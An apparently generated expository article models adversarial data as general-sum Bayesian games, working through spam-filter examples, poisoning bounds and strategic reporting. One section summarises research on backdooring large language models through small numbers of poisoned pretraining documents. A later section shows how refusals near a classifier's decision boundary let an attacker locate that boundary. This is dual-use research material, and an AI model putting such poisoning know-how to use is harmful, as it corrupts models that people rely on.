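# Adversarial data as a general-sum Bayesian game between a learner and a data generator

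## Background: an opponent who shapes the data, and games with unknown payoffs

A Bayesian regression game is a mathematical model of a contest between a learner and a data generator. The learner chooses the parameters of a predictive model. The data generator can change the data to move the model's predictions towards its own targets, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Their interests conflict but are not exactly opposed, and the learner has only a probability distribution over what the data generator wants. Most research on such games uses email spam as its running example.

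An email provider collects messages, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and fits a filter to them. Spam senders then find that fewer of their messages arrive. They work from templates, which networks of hijacked computers fill in and send, so one edit changes a whole campaign. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes the early years of statistical filtering. Simple filters did well at first, but spammers soon learned to insert words typical of ordinary mail and to break up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Providers changed their filters to catch these tricks, and the spammers moved on to new ones.

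Standard methods for fitting a model assume that training data and future data come from the same probability distribution, and the senders' edits break that assumption. The distribution of email would drift even without these edits. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, give the example of the word "hurricane", which may separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data and be missing from later messages. Unlike this kind of drift, the senders' edits depend on the filter. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for tracking gradual drift miss this dependence. A provider cannot just forecast next month's mail and fit a filter to the forecast, because its choice of filter partly determines what that mail will be.

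The same structure appears well outside email. Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, lists credit card fraudsters who adjust the size and place of their withdrawals to avoid alerts, intruders who vary their attacks on a network, and viruses that mutate under pressure from a drug whose success a pharmacologist is trying to predict. A virus has no aims, but the model applies as long as the data change roughly as they would if someone were minimising a cost. For email, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, simplify the problem by merging all senders, honest and abusive, into a single data generator, because they study the contest between senders and recipient rather than the competition among senders.

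### A linear filter

A linear model turns each message into a vector x of numbers, for instance the count of each word in a fixed vocabulary, and computes the score xᵀw, where w is a vector of weights. Suppose the filter blocks every message with a positive score, and that "prize" has weight 0.5 and "meeting" has weight −0.3. A message that contains "prize" twice scores 1.0, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting" four times, the score falls to −0.2 and the message goes through. To choose the weights, the learner stacks the n training messages as the rows of a matrix X, with labels y (say +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail), and measures the error on message i by the squared loss (xᵢᵀw − yᵢ)². Ridge regression minimises the total loss plus a penalty on large weights,

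Σᵢ (xᵢᵀw − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is unique: w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix.

The penalty is usually meant to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the training sample, but it also gives some protection against a hostile sender. An edit that changes x by δ changes the score by δᵀw, which is at most ‖δ‖‖w‖ in size, so smaller weights limit how far an edit of a given length can move the score. Globerson and Roweis object that such penalties spread weight evenly over the features without regard to the task, and λ‖w‖² doesn't take into account which edits are easy for a sender or which predictions the sender wants. The learner needs a model of the opponent to use that information.

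### Costs, best responses and equilibria

Game theory describes each player by a set of available actions and a cost function, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The provider's cost rises with the amount of spam that gets through, which takes up processing and storage, and with the amount of legitimate mail the filter loses, which can harm its business far more. A sender's cost rises with the number of messages that fail to arrive and the damage that rewriting does to its messages. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer helps sell the product.

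A small example with invented payoffs illustrates the main definitions. The provider chooses between a lenient filter and a strict one. The strict filter catches more disguised spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. The sender chooses between a plain template and a rewritten one. The sender may be an advertiser, whose sales pitch is much less effective when rewritten, or a phisher, who only needs the recipient to click a link to a fake bank page and cares little about the wording.

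| Filter | Template | Provider's cost | Cost to an advertiser | Cost to a phisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Plain | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lenient | Rewritten | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Strict | Plain | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Strict | Rewritten | 5 | 7 | 4 |

A best response is an action that minimises a player's cost given what the other player does. The provider's best response to the plain template is the lenient filter (a cost of 2 rather than 4), and its best response to the rewritten template is the strict filter (5 rather than 9). An advertiser does best with the plain template whichever filter the provider runs.

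A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. The only equilibrium is the lenient filter with the plain template if the provider knows it faces an advertiser, and the strict filter with the rewritten template if it knows it faces a phisher. Other games may have several equilibria, or none if the players cannot randomise.

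A minimax strategy minimises a player's worst-case loss over the opponent's actions, and the player can work it out without knowing the opponent's losses. The provider can lose 9 with the lenient filter and at most 5 with the strict filter, so the minimax choice is strict. Against an advertiser this choice is too pessimistic, because the provider loses 4 when it could have lost 2, to guard against a rewritten template that no sensible advertiser would send.

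That reasoning would fail in a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, so the opponent's best move is always the one that hurts the other player most. The game in the table is general-sum, meaning the players' costs may conflict, coincide or be unrelated. When an advertiser facing the lenient filter switches from the plain template to the rewritten one, the provider's cost rises from 2 to 9 and the advertiser's from 3 to 6, leaving both worse off, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

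The order of moves also matters. In a simultaneous game, each player acts without knowing the other's choice. A provider that installs its filter on Monday and a sender who writes a template on Thursday still move simultaneously if the sender has learned nothing about the filter in between. In a sequential game, one player acts first and the other observes the action before responding, as when a spammer sends test messages to his own account until he knows what the filter lets through. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) studies the sequential case because spammers do experiment with filters. If the provider moves first in the table, the outcome is the same as in simultaneous play, because each kind of sender has one template that is best against both filters. The order can change the outcome in other games, and it does so in the table if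 a phisher moves first and the provider sees the template before choosing a filter. The phisher then sends the plain template, because the provider would respond to it with the lenient filter and he would lose 3, whereas the provider would respond to the rewritten template with the strict filter and he would lose 4.

Brückner also considers a data generator who moves first, so the provider can inspect the new messages, without labels, before fitting the filter. The provider then no longer faces a strategic problem and only has to correct for a known shift in the inputs. All of these games are one-shot, although the real contest goes on for years. Brückner defends this simplification by arguing that a game over many rounds is much harder to solve, and that a researcher could test the solution only by playing several rounds against real spammers.

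### A player who does not know the opponent's payoffs

The provider in the example could choose a filter if it knew which sender it faced, but usually it does not. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, explained why game theory had made so little progress with such cases. If neither player knows the other's payoffs, the provider's choice depends on what it believes about the sender's payoffs, on what it believes the sender believes about the provider's payoffs, and so on. Representing these beliefs as probabilities requires an endless hierarchy of distributions over distributions.

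Harsanyi replaced the whole hierarchy of beliefs with one lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a type for each player. A type is everything the player knows privately: payoffs, resources, and information about others. Each player learns his own type but not the opponent's, and all players know the probabilities that govern the draw. They therefore all know the rules of the game, like card players who know the deck but cannot see the other hand, and game theory already had methods for such games. Harsanyi also interpreted the same mathematics as chance drawing the players themselves from hypothetical populations of mixed types. This interpretation fits spam fairly well, since a provider does deal with a mixed population of senders.

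The device also covers uncertainty about what a player can do. A provider may not know, for example, whether a sender can imitate the format of a bank's messages. Harsanyi treats an unavailable action as an available one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it, which turns uncertainty about abilities into uncertainty about payoffs.

In a Bayesian regression game, only the data generator has a private type. This type consists of cost weights c_d, one for each training example, which measure how much the data generator cares about the model's prediction on that example. The learner has a prior q, which is a probability distribution over these weights. The data generator's strategy σ specifies, for every possible value of c_d, how it would transform the original sample X into a new sample X̄.

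A Bayesian equilibrium then pairs a model that is best for the learner on average over the types with a plan that gives each type's best response to that model. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi showed that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery. In the table's example, let p be the prior probability that the sender is a phisher. Advertisers send the plain template and phishers the rewritten one, so the provider's average cost is 2(1 − p) + 9p = 2 + 7p with the lenient filter and 4(1 − p) + 5p = 4 + p with the strict one. These costs are equal at p = 1/3, so the equilibrium filter is lenient below that value and strict above it. A provider that thinks one sender in five is a phisher minimizes its expected cost, at 3.4, by running the lenient filter, even though the strict filter is better in the worst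 case.

Harsanyi's construction also generally requires the sender to know q, which is a lot to expect of a real spammer. In a simultaneous game, the sender cannot see the filter and has to predict it, and the filter depends on q. This requirement doesn't arise in the example because neither kind of sender needs to predict anything.

### From worst-case classifiers to Bayesian games

The early work on adversarial data mostly assumed the worst case, which doesn't require specifying what the opponent wants. Brückner and colleagues begin their account of it with a 2002 classifier by Lanckriet and colleagues, which minimises the largest possible probability of error given only the mean and covariance of each class. El Ghaoui and colleagues followed in 2003 with a model for inputs that may lie anywhere in a box around each training point. Globerson and Roweis's 2006 classifier guards against an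 opponent who deletes up to a fixed number of the most useful features from each message.

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues gave the spammer separate costs but assumed that each side knows all the other's parameters. They conceded that this is unlikely in practice and left imprecisely known costs to future work. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* described a simultaneous game between learner and data generator in which the two sides' costs are known but need not sum to zero. They published a sequential version in 2011, and in 2012 they revised the theory of the simultaneous game with Christian Kanzow.

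In 2013, *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, by Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, made the data generator's objective private and gave the learner a prior over it. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, extended the theory from quadratic costs to a broader class of smooth convex costs. Researchers have also continued to study the sequential game. Most recently, *Countering adversarial evasion* (2025) applies a leader-follower model to regression when adversaries alter the inputs of a model already in use.

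## What the data generator changes: future data, training data or reported data

In the games of Großhans and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues, the spam sender changes the messages he is going to send, and the email provider alters a copy of its message archive to allow for those changes. The archive itself stays as it was. The wording of both papers could easily suggest that the sender has broken into the archive and edited it, because Großhans and colleagues gave the adversary in the first Bayesian regression game "some control over the data generation process", and Guo and colleagues write of a perturbed version of the training matrix. Other models do let an opponent corrupt the archive, or let the owner of the data decide what to disclose, and they lead to different games.

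### The transformed training sample

Guo and colleagues describe the game with two distributions, μ and μ̄. The training examples come from μ. The data generator incurs a penalty for transforming μ into μ̄, which produces the examples the model is later used on. The learner wants a low expected loss under μ̄ but cannot compute this loss because it knows neither distribution. It has only a sample X from μ and the labels y, so it transforms X the way the generator would transform μ and sums its losses over the rows of the result, X̄. Each row keeps its original label because, for example, a spam message is still spam after its sender disguises it.

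Suppose the archive holds 1,000 messages, 400 of them spam, and the provider expects senders to add the word "meeting" four times to every spam message. The provider adds 4 to the "meeting" column in the 400 spam rows and leaves the other 600 rows unchanged. In X the word was a sign of legitimate mail, which may be why the filter described earlier gave it a weight of −0.3. In X̄ it is common in spam, so a model fitted to X̄ is unlikely to treat it as a sign of legitimate mail. But if the model doesn't, the sender has little reason to add the word, so the game has to determine w and X̄ together. The cost of transforming the data also limits the edits that the provider needs to consider, since Brückner and colleagues point out that it can rule out changes to legitimate mail, for instance, or changes that would make a spam message harmless.

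Brückner and colleagues also warn that the transformed sample "must not be mistaken for test data". Test data are new messages, which the data generator produces under μ̄ after both players have committed themselves. X̄ contains rewritten versions of the same 1,000 messages as before, so it usually keeps coincidences from the original sample. For example, most of the legitimate messages in the archive might mention an invoice because the provider collected them at the end of a quarter. A learner that fitted X̄ as closely as possible would build that coincidence into its weights. They give this as the reason why the learner's cost function still includes a penalty such as λ‖w‖². The transformation accounts for the sender's edits, but the penalty is still needed to limit overfitting to a finite sample, as in ordinary ridge regression.

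For the same reason, a low loss on X̄ is weak evidence that the filter will do well next month. The learner chose w to make that loss low, and it computed X̄ from its own assumptions about the sender. If those assumptions are wrong, X̄ contains edits that nobody will make, and the learner can find this out only from later mail.

In the basic version of the game, the two sides move simultaneously, even though the altered messages appear only after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) classifies such games as simultaneous defend-attack games. If the sender probes the finished filter, the game is sequential.

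The sender's edits do end up in the archive in one situation, when the provider adds each wave of altered mail to its training data and refits the filter. Brückner and colleagues suggest treating this as the same simultaneous game played repeatedly. But the provider wants those messages in its archive because, once it has labelled them correctly, they are good evidence of what spam looks like now.

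### Corrupted training data

Evasion means changing the inputs that a trained model receives in use, whereas poisoning means changing the data used to train it. A poisoner acts before training, and the learner sees only the corrupted sample, usually without knowing which rows are corrupt. In the standard case, the model must then perform well on clean data.

Evasion changes the true cost from the expected loss under μ to the expected loss under μ̄, but leaves the training sample unchanged. Under poisoning, the true cost is still the expected loss under μ, but the sum that the learner minimises no longer approximates it well. The two attacks therefore need opposite remedies, and using the wrong one could make things worse. The learner responds to evasion by modifying a clean sample as its opponent would, and to poisoning by trying to undo modifications already made, for example by discarding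 suspicious rows.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage directly by training language models on text in which they had corrupted a fraction η of the tokens (the word fragments that such models process). They then compared the perplexity of these models on clean text with that of matching models trained without corruption. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cη^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number.

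That was unexpected, because a simple argument gives an exponent of 2. If the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, a small amount of poison moves the fitted parameters by a distance proportional to η. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to the square of that distance. Halving the poison should then cut the damage to a quarter.

Halder and colleagues obtain smaller exponents from a version of ridge regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal and the learner caps the influence of each example. A higher cap keeps more of the signal but also gives the poison more influence, and balancing the two leads to damage that grows as a fractional power of η. If the probability of an example more extreme than t falls as t⁻³, the damage grows as η^0.6 when the number of features grows at the same rate as the number of examples, and as η^(4/3)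 when examples are plentiful. In both cases, a small amount of poison does more harm than the smooth argument implies.

### The poisoned coin

Halder and colleagues measured the overall loss of quality. A poisoner targeting a particular victim can concentrate on a single prediction. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) worked out how much harm such an attacker can do. Their analysis starts from a guessing game with a coin that shows 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

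The attacker chooses p. The coin is then tossed n times to produce a record, and once more for the learner to predict. The attacker sees all n + 1 tosses and may alter up to a fraction η of the record. The learner sees only the altered record before guessing. With a long, clean record, the learner could find out which side is more likely and always guess that side, and it would be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The excess error is the learner's actual error probability minus this clean optimum.

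Chornomaz and colleagues prove that an attacker can force an excess error of order √η on any learner. The constants in the following argument are filled in for illustration. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner guesses 1 after an unaltered record from a coin with bias p. Suppose that the learner's excess error without an attacker is at most √η, since otherwise the error is already that large. For a coin with bias ½ + 2√η, guessing 0 is wrong with probability 4√η higher than guessing 1, so F must be at least ¾ there. By symmetry, F is at most ¼ at bias ½ − 2√η. F therefore rises by at least ½ over an interval of length 4√η. If this interval is divided into 2/√η pieces of length 2η, F must rise by at least √η/4 over one of them.

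The attacker picks the coin whose bias p* lies in the middle of that piece. If the further toss is 1, he alters the record to look as if it came from a coin with bias p* − η, and if it is 0, from a coin with bias p* + η. Either way he pushes the learner towards the wrong guess, and the excess error is about half the rise in F, or √η/8. Because of the square root, cutting the attacker's budget to a hundredth reduces the excess error only to a tenth.

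For richer models the bound is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. The proof uses d coins and lets the attacker use the whole budget on the one that matters. That coin supplies only about 1/d of the record, so he can alter a fraction dη of its tosses. He also has to draw the coins' biases independently at random, or the learner might infer one from the others. Collecting more data does not remove the problem, because for every learning rule there is a fixed distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

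A learner can match the bound, but only by randomising. Chornomaz and colleagues construct one that picks a model at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the model's training error rises. They cite an earlier proof by Hanneke and colleagues that an attacker with a small budget can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 1. For example, suppose a learner always guesses the majority side in n tosses of a fair coin. The number of 1s usually lies within about √n of n/2, so an attacker can decide which side has the majority by altering a few times √n tosses. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reached the related conclusion that its game between a poisoner and a defender has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomisation.

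The coin problem differs from a Bayesian regression game in both its timing and the players' interests. In the coin problem, the attacker's only aim is to make the learner fail, so their interests are exactly opposed and the learner doesn't need a prior over what the attacker wants.

### A poisoning game with costs on both sides

Poisoning can also be a general-sum game. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) study vehicles that exchange safety messages and jointly train a model to recognise false ones. In federated learning, each vehicle trains on its own data and shares only the resulting model. An attacker who controls some of the vehicles alters harmless training messages to resemble malicious ones but keeps their "benign" label, so the model learns to let malicious messages through. The defender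 can look for messages whose features do not fit their labels and relabel them.

Let r be the probability that the attack succeeds without the defence and r′ the lower probability that it succeeds with it. The attacker gains this probability and the defender loses it, which would make the game zero-sum if acting were free. But attacking costs a and defending costs k, so when both sides act they waste a + k between them. The two sides choose simultaneously and know each other's costs. The equilibrium depends on where the costs fall:

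| Cost of attacking | Cost of defending | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Above r | Any | No attack and no defence |
| Below r′ | Below r − r′ | Attack and defence |
| Below r | Above r − r′ | Attack without defence |
| Between r′ and r | Below r − r′ | Both sides randomise |

In the last case, attacking is worthwhile only if the defender does nothing, and defending is worthwhile only if an attack is likely enough. The attacker attacks with probability k/(r − r′), and the defender defends with probability (r − a)/(r − r′). With invented values of r = 0.8, r′ = 0.2, a = 0.5 and k = 0.15, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time and the defender defends half the time. Each side's probability depends on the other side's cost because it must leave the other side indifferent between acting and not acting. Lowering the cost of defence therefore makes attacks less frequent.

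Sagduyu and colleagues conclude that their defence shifts the equilibrium towards fewer attacks. By their formulas, however, the region where the attacker never attacks depends only on r, which the defence does not change. A good defence can still turn constant attacks into occasional ones.

This attack also combines poisoning with evasion, because the attacker changes both the training data and the later inputs. Sagduyu and colleagues count it as successful when malicious messages, altered in the same way as the poisoned training messages, are classified as benign. Accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changes, so testing the model only on clean data would miss the attack.

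### How much poison large models need

The same is true of backdoors in large language models, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that poisoning 0.1% of the training text affected the finished model, that the effect grew with model size, and that some of it remained when only 0.0005% was poisoned.

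Some poisoning effects fade more in larger models after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poison that made models favour one answer over another had a measurable effect even at 0.001% of tokens. Later instruction fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in one with 1.3 billion. A general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a rare trigger, because ordinary training examples seldom contain the trigger. Diluting the poison is not a dependable remedy, since *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen the effect.

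The coin problem measures the attacker's budget as a fraction of the data, so a fixed number of poisoned documents would become less dangerous as the training set grows. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that for backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters more than the fraction. A game about poisoning large models should therefore not assume that the effort an attack requires rises in proportion to the training set.

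### Choosing what to report

A data owner can also influence a model by choosing what to tell the learner. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) models a user who holds a private dataset and sends the learner a report about it. The user can send any report without penalty, and the learner cannot verify it. The learner knows the prior probability of each possible dataset and what the user wants. It uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the datasets that would have led the user to send this report, then chooses the model that is best for it on average under those weights.

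The simplest case has a single model parameter. The learner's ideal value lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely beforehand, and only the user knows it. The user wants the learner to choose a value that is higher by b. If the learner took reports literally, the user would always exaggerate, and the learner would soon stop believing the reports. Vague reports can still be credible. Suppose the user reports only "low" or "high", with the boundary at t. The learner responds with the middle of the corresponding range, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. The user reports honestly only if the two responses are equally good for the user when the ideal value is exactly t, so the value the user then wants, t + b, must lie halfway between them. This gives t = ½ − 2b, which is positive only if b is below ¼. With b = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 and the learner chooses 0.15 or 0.65. With b = 0.01, as many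 as seven different reports can be credible. Once b reaches ¼, no report can influence the learner.

With several parameters, more honest reporting is possible, because the user has a reason to mislead only along the direction in which the two sides disagree. Aryal and colleagues show that if the prior is spherically symmetric around its mean, the user's report can have some influence on the learner however large the conflict. They mainly want to protect users from a learner with commercial biases, but the equilibrium depends only on the gap between what the two sides want, so the analysis also covers a user who wants to mislead an honest learner.

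This model and the Bayesian regression game both have a prior and a private type. In this model the private information is the dataset, and everyone knows the players' aims. In the Bayesian regression game the learner has the dataset but does not know the data generator's cost weights c_d. The learner does not update its prior q before choosing w, because the data generator has sent it nothing from which it could infer c_d.

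### A Bayesian victim without a Bayesian game

The word "Bayesian" can also describe the victim's method of inference. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) consider a statistician who uses data to update a prior over a model's parameters. An attacker who knows the data, the prior and the model deletes or duplicates a few observations before the statistician sees them. In one experiment, a regulator uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home in one county needs treatment, which costs 2,000. With the full data, the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so the regulator orders treatment. After the attacker deletes seven homes, all in other counties, the estimate falls to 1,976 and the regulator does nothing. Naveiro and colleagues chose the county because the decision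 there was already close.

The statistician's prior is about radon levels, whereas the learner's prior q is about an opponent. The statistician does not suspect an opponent, so the attacker solves an optimisation problem against a fixed procedure, and there is no equilibrium to find. The problem would become a game if the statistician anticipated tampering and adjusted the analysis, and a Bayesian game if he also had a prior over what the attacker wanted. Naveiro and colleagues note that existing Bayesian defences that model an attacker deal with evasion, and they leave the extension to poisoning for future work.

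The table compares these cases. "First move" refers to the order in which the players act on the data and the model.

| Case | What the opponent changes | When | First move | Does the Bayesian regression game apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by a sender who cannot see the filter | Inputs the model meets in use | After training | Simultaneous | Yes, if the learner has a prior over c_d |
| Evasion by a sender who can see the filter | Inputs the model meets in use | After training | Learner | Same costs, but the solution is the learner's best commitment |
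| Targeted poisoning (Chornomaz and colleagues) | Up to a fraction η of the training sample | Before training | Attacker, who sees the sample and the target | No; the interests are exactly opposed |
| Federated poisoning (Sagduyu and colleagues) | Training messages, and malicious messages in use | Before and after training | Simultaneous | No; general-sum, but both sides know the costs |
| Strategic reporting (Aryal and colleagues) | The report of a private dataset | Before training | Data owner | No; the dataset is private and the aims are known |
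| Poisoned Bayesian inference (Naveiro and colleagues) | Which observations the statistician sees | Before inference | Attacker | No; the statistician does not anticipate an opponent |

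## General-sum conflict compared with worst-case training

Most researchers who defend models against evasion leave the opponent's motives out of the problem and prepare for the most damaging edit he could make. Their usual method, adversarial training, solves a minimax problem:

min_w Σᵢ max_{‖x̄ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(w, x̄ᵢ, yᵢ).

Here ℓ is the learner's loss on one example, and ε limits how far the opponent can move each input. The inner maximum finds the worst permitted version of each example, and the outer minimum finds the weights that do best on those versions. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) traces the many methods of this kind to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues. In image classification ε is often 8/255, which lets the opponent change each colour value in each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

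A training program usually approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves each image a small step in a direction that raises the loss, brings the image back within the limit if necessary, and repeats. It then updates the weights using the altered images and attacks again.

For the linear filter with squared loss, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Since an edit can move the score by at most ε‖w‖, the worst loss on message i is (|xᵢᵀw − yᵢ| + ε‖w‖)². The opponent increases whatever error the filter already makes. If the filter scores a legitimate invoice slightly too high, the imagined opponent pushes the score higher still, towards blocking it, which a real spam sender would probably have no reason to do.

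The minimax problem fits a zero-sum game, in which a learner that prepares for the worst case correctly predicts what the data generator will do. If the data generator has a goal other than maximizing the learner's loss, the learner puts part of its effort into defending against attacks that the generator has no reason to make.

### Opponents with aims of their own

Brückner and colleagues contrast a fraudster, who wants to maximise his profit from stolen account details, with an email provider, which wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms. Their goals conflict, but the fraudster earns nothing when a false alarm loses the provider a customer. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) makes the same point about road signs. Someone who wants to disrupt traffic gains more if a car classifies "stop" as "yield" than if it classifies "no left turn" as "right turn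 only", but the minimax problem counts both errors equally.

Even when the opponent wants an error, causing it may cost him more than he gains. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and assume that a fraudster attacks only if this utility is at least some margin τ. Suppose he can get a transaction past a fraud detector by buying a different phone for $300. The phone is worth buying for a $2,000 transaction but not for a $200 one. A separate budget for each transaction, equal to its gain minus τ, therefore replaces the single limit ε.

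Kireev and colleagues tested defences on three datasets and found that giving every example equal importance in training could make a model less robust against attackers who valued some attacks more than others. Training against profit-seekers worked well both against these attackers and against those who valued all attacks equally. Ignoring the attacker's motives can therefore leave the most lucrative attacks open. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) found that limiting how far the adversary can move the data produced good classifiers more consistently.

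Effort on its own, however, takes the game only a short way from the zero-sum case. Suppose the opponent does want to maximise the learner's total loss L(w, X̄), but also pays Ω_d(X, X̄) for transforming the data, while the learner pays L(w, X̄) + λ‖w‖². These costs do not sum to zero. Brückner and Scheffer nevertheless proved in 2009 that if this game has a unique equilibrium, it solves the minimax problem for the joint cost

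L(w, X̄) + λ‖w‖² − Ω_d(X, X̄).

A player's best response does not change when his cost function gains a term that only the other player controls. If the opponent wants to raise the learner's loss but also to limit his own effort, the learner can therefore keep the minimax method and subtract the opponent's effort from the loss that the opponent maximises. In general, no such adjustment works when the opponent wants different predictions from those the learner wants.

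### The strict and the lenient filter

How much a learner loses by assuming the worst depends on the costs. This example again uses a strict and a lenient filter, with new invented costs, and the sender chooses between plain and disguised spam. Disguising spam takes work and weakens the sales pitch. The last column shows the costs of a purely hostile sender, which are the learner's costs with the sign reversed.

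| Filter | Spam | Learner's cost | Cost to a profit-seeking sender | Cost to a hostile sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Disguised | 4 | 5 | −4 |
| Strict | Plain | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Lenient | Disguised | 8 | 4 | −8 |
| Lenient | Plain | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Plain spam is dominant for the profit-seeker, meaning it is his better choice against either filter. His loss is 4 rather than 5 against the strict filter, and 1 rather than 4 against the lenient one. The learner's best response to plain spam is the lenient filter, so the only equilibrium is the lenient filter with plain spam, and the learner's loss is 1.

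A minimax learner installs the strict filter because its worst-case loss is 4 rather than 8. The profit-seeking spammer still sends plain spam, and the learner's loss is 3.

Suppose the sender is hostile with probability p. A hostile sender disguises his spam whichever filter he faces, so the learner's average loss is (1 − p) + 8p = 1 + 7p with the lenient filter and 3(1 − p) + 4p = 3 + p with the strict one. The lenient filter is better only if p is below 1/3, the same threshold as in the earlier phisher example.

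Let p be the probability the learner assigns to the sender being hostile. Nash play against a known profit-seeker is the case p = 0, and the minimax choice is what the learner would choose at p = 1. Both are special cases of a Bayesian game, in which the learner has ruled out one of the types. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) studies a detection problem with the same structure. The data comes from an attacker with probability θ and from a normal user otherwise, and the defender has to decide which from a sequence of observations. The Bayesian regression game extends the idea to continuous costs and types.

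### When a guarantee is worth its price

Someone who favours minimax can accept this arithmetic and still install the strict filter, because it limits the learner's loss to 4 whether the sender wants money, revenge or something the provider has not thought of. The case for the lenient filter depends on the assumptions that the sender's losses are roughly those in the table and that he acts on them. If either assumption is wrong, the learner may lose 8.

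Brückner and Scheffer concede that the minimax solution still gives the lowest upper bound on the learner's cost when nothing is known about the opponent's goals. They also note that equilibrium play can lead to a higher cost than minimax if the opponent is willing to hurt himself to hurt the learner.

The strict filter's guarantee works like insurance. Compared with the lenient filter, it loses the learner 2 more if the sender wants profit and saves 4 if he is hostile. It gives a lower average loss when p, the probability that the sender is hostile, exceeds the extra loss divided by the sum of the extra loss and the saving, here 2/(2 + 4). If the learner lost 80 instead of 8 to disguised spam under the lenient filter, the saving would be 76 and the threshold would fall to 2/78, or one hostile sender in 39. A guarantee is therefore worthwhile when the failure it prevents is much worse than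 the routine loss, even if hostile opponents are rare. It is also attractive when the learner has no evidence from which to estimate p, or could not survive one bad outcome long enough for the average to matter. It is probably not worthwhile for everyday advertising spam, where failures are frequent and small and the motive is fairly clear.

Worst-case training is more plausibly worthwhile as insurance against harmful answers from a language model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sets up a zero-sum game between an attacker, which writes prompts, and a defender, which answers them. Its main theorem is that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every prompt the attacker could write. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns a reward of zero, because it is safe but unhelpful. If some prompt drew a harmful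 answer with a negative reward, the attacker would send it and the defender would do better by refusing, so no such prompt can exist at an equilibrium. Training only approximates the equilibrium, so this guarantee does not extend to actual trained models.

Minimax protects the learner whatever the opponent wants, but only against the actions that the learner has included in the problem. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows how much an omitted action can matter. If the opponent knows a classifier's decision boundary and is trying to move an input across it, the classifier should decline to answer near the boundary. But if the opponent doesn't know the boundary, he can infer from each refusal that his input is close to it, and so find it by binary search. The number of queries he needs then grows roughly with log(1/e) instead of 1/e, where e is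 the error he will tolerate. Reducing his error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about one and a half times as many queries instead of ten times as many. Declining near the boundary is the best defence against the first opponent but the worst against the second, so a learner that has considered only one of them has no guarantee against both.

A learner can also get a narrower guarantee while knowing less about the attacker. In Kireev and colleagues' setting, the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that is robust against an attacker with those costs is also robust against any attacker with higher costs.

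### The price in image classifiers

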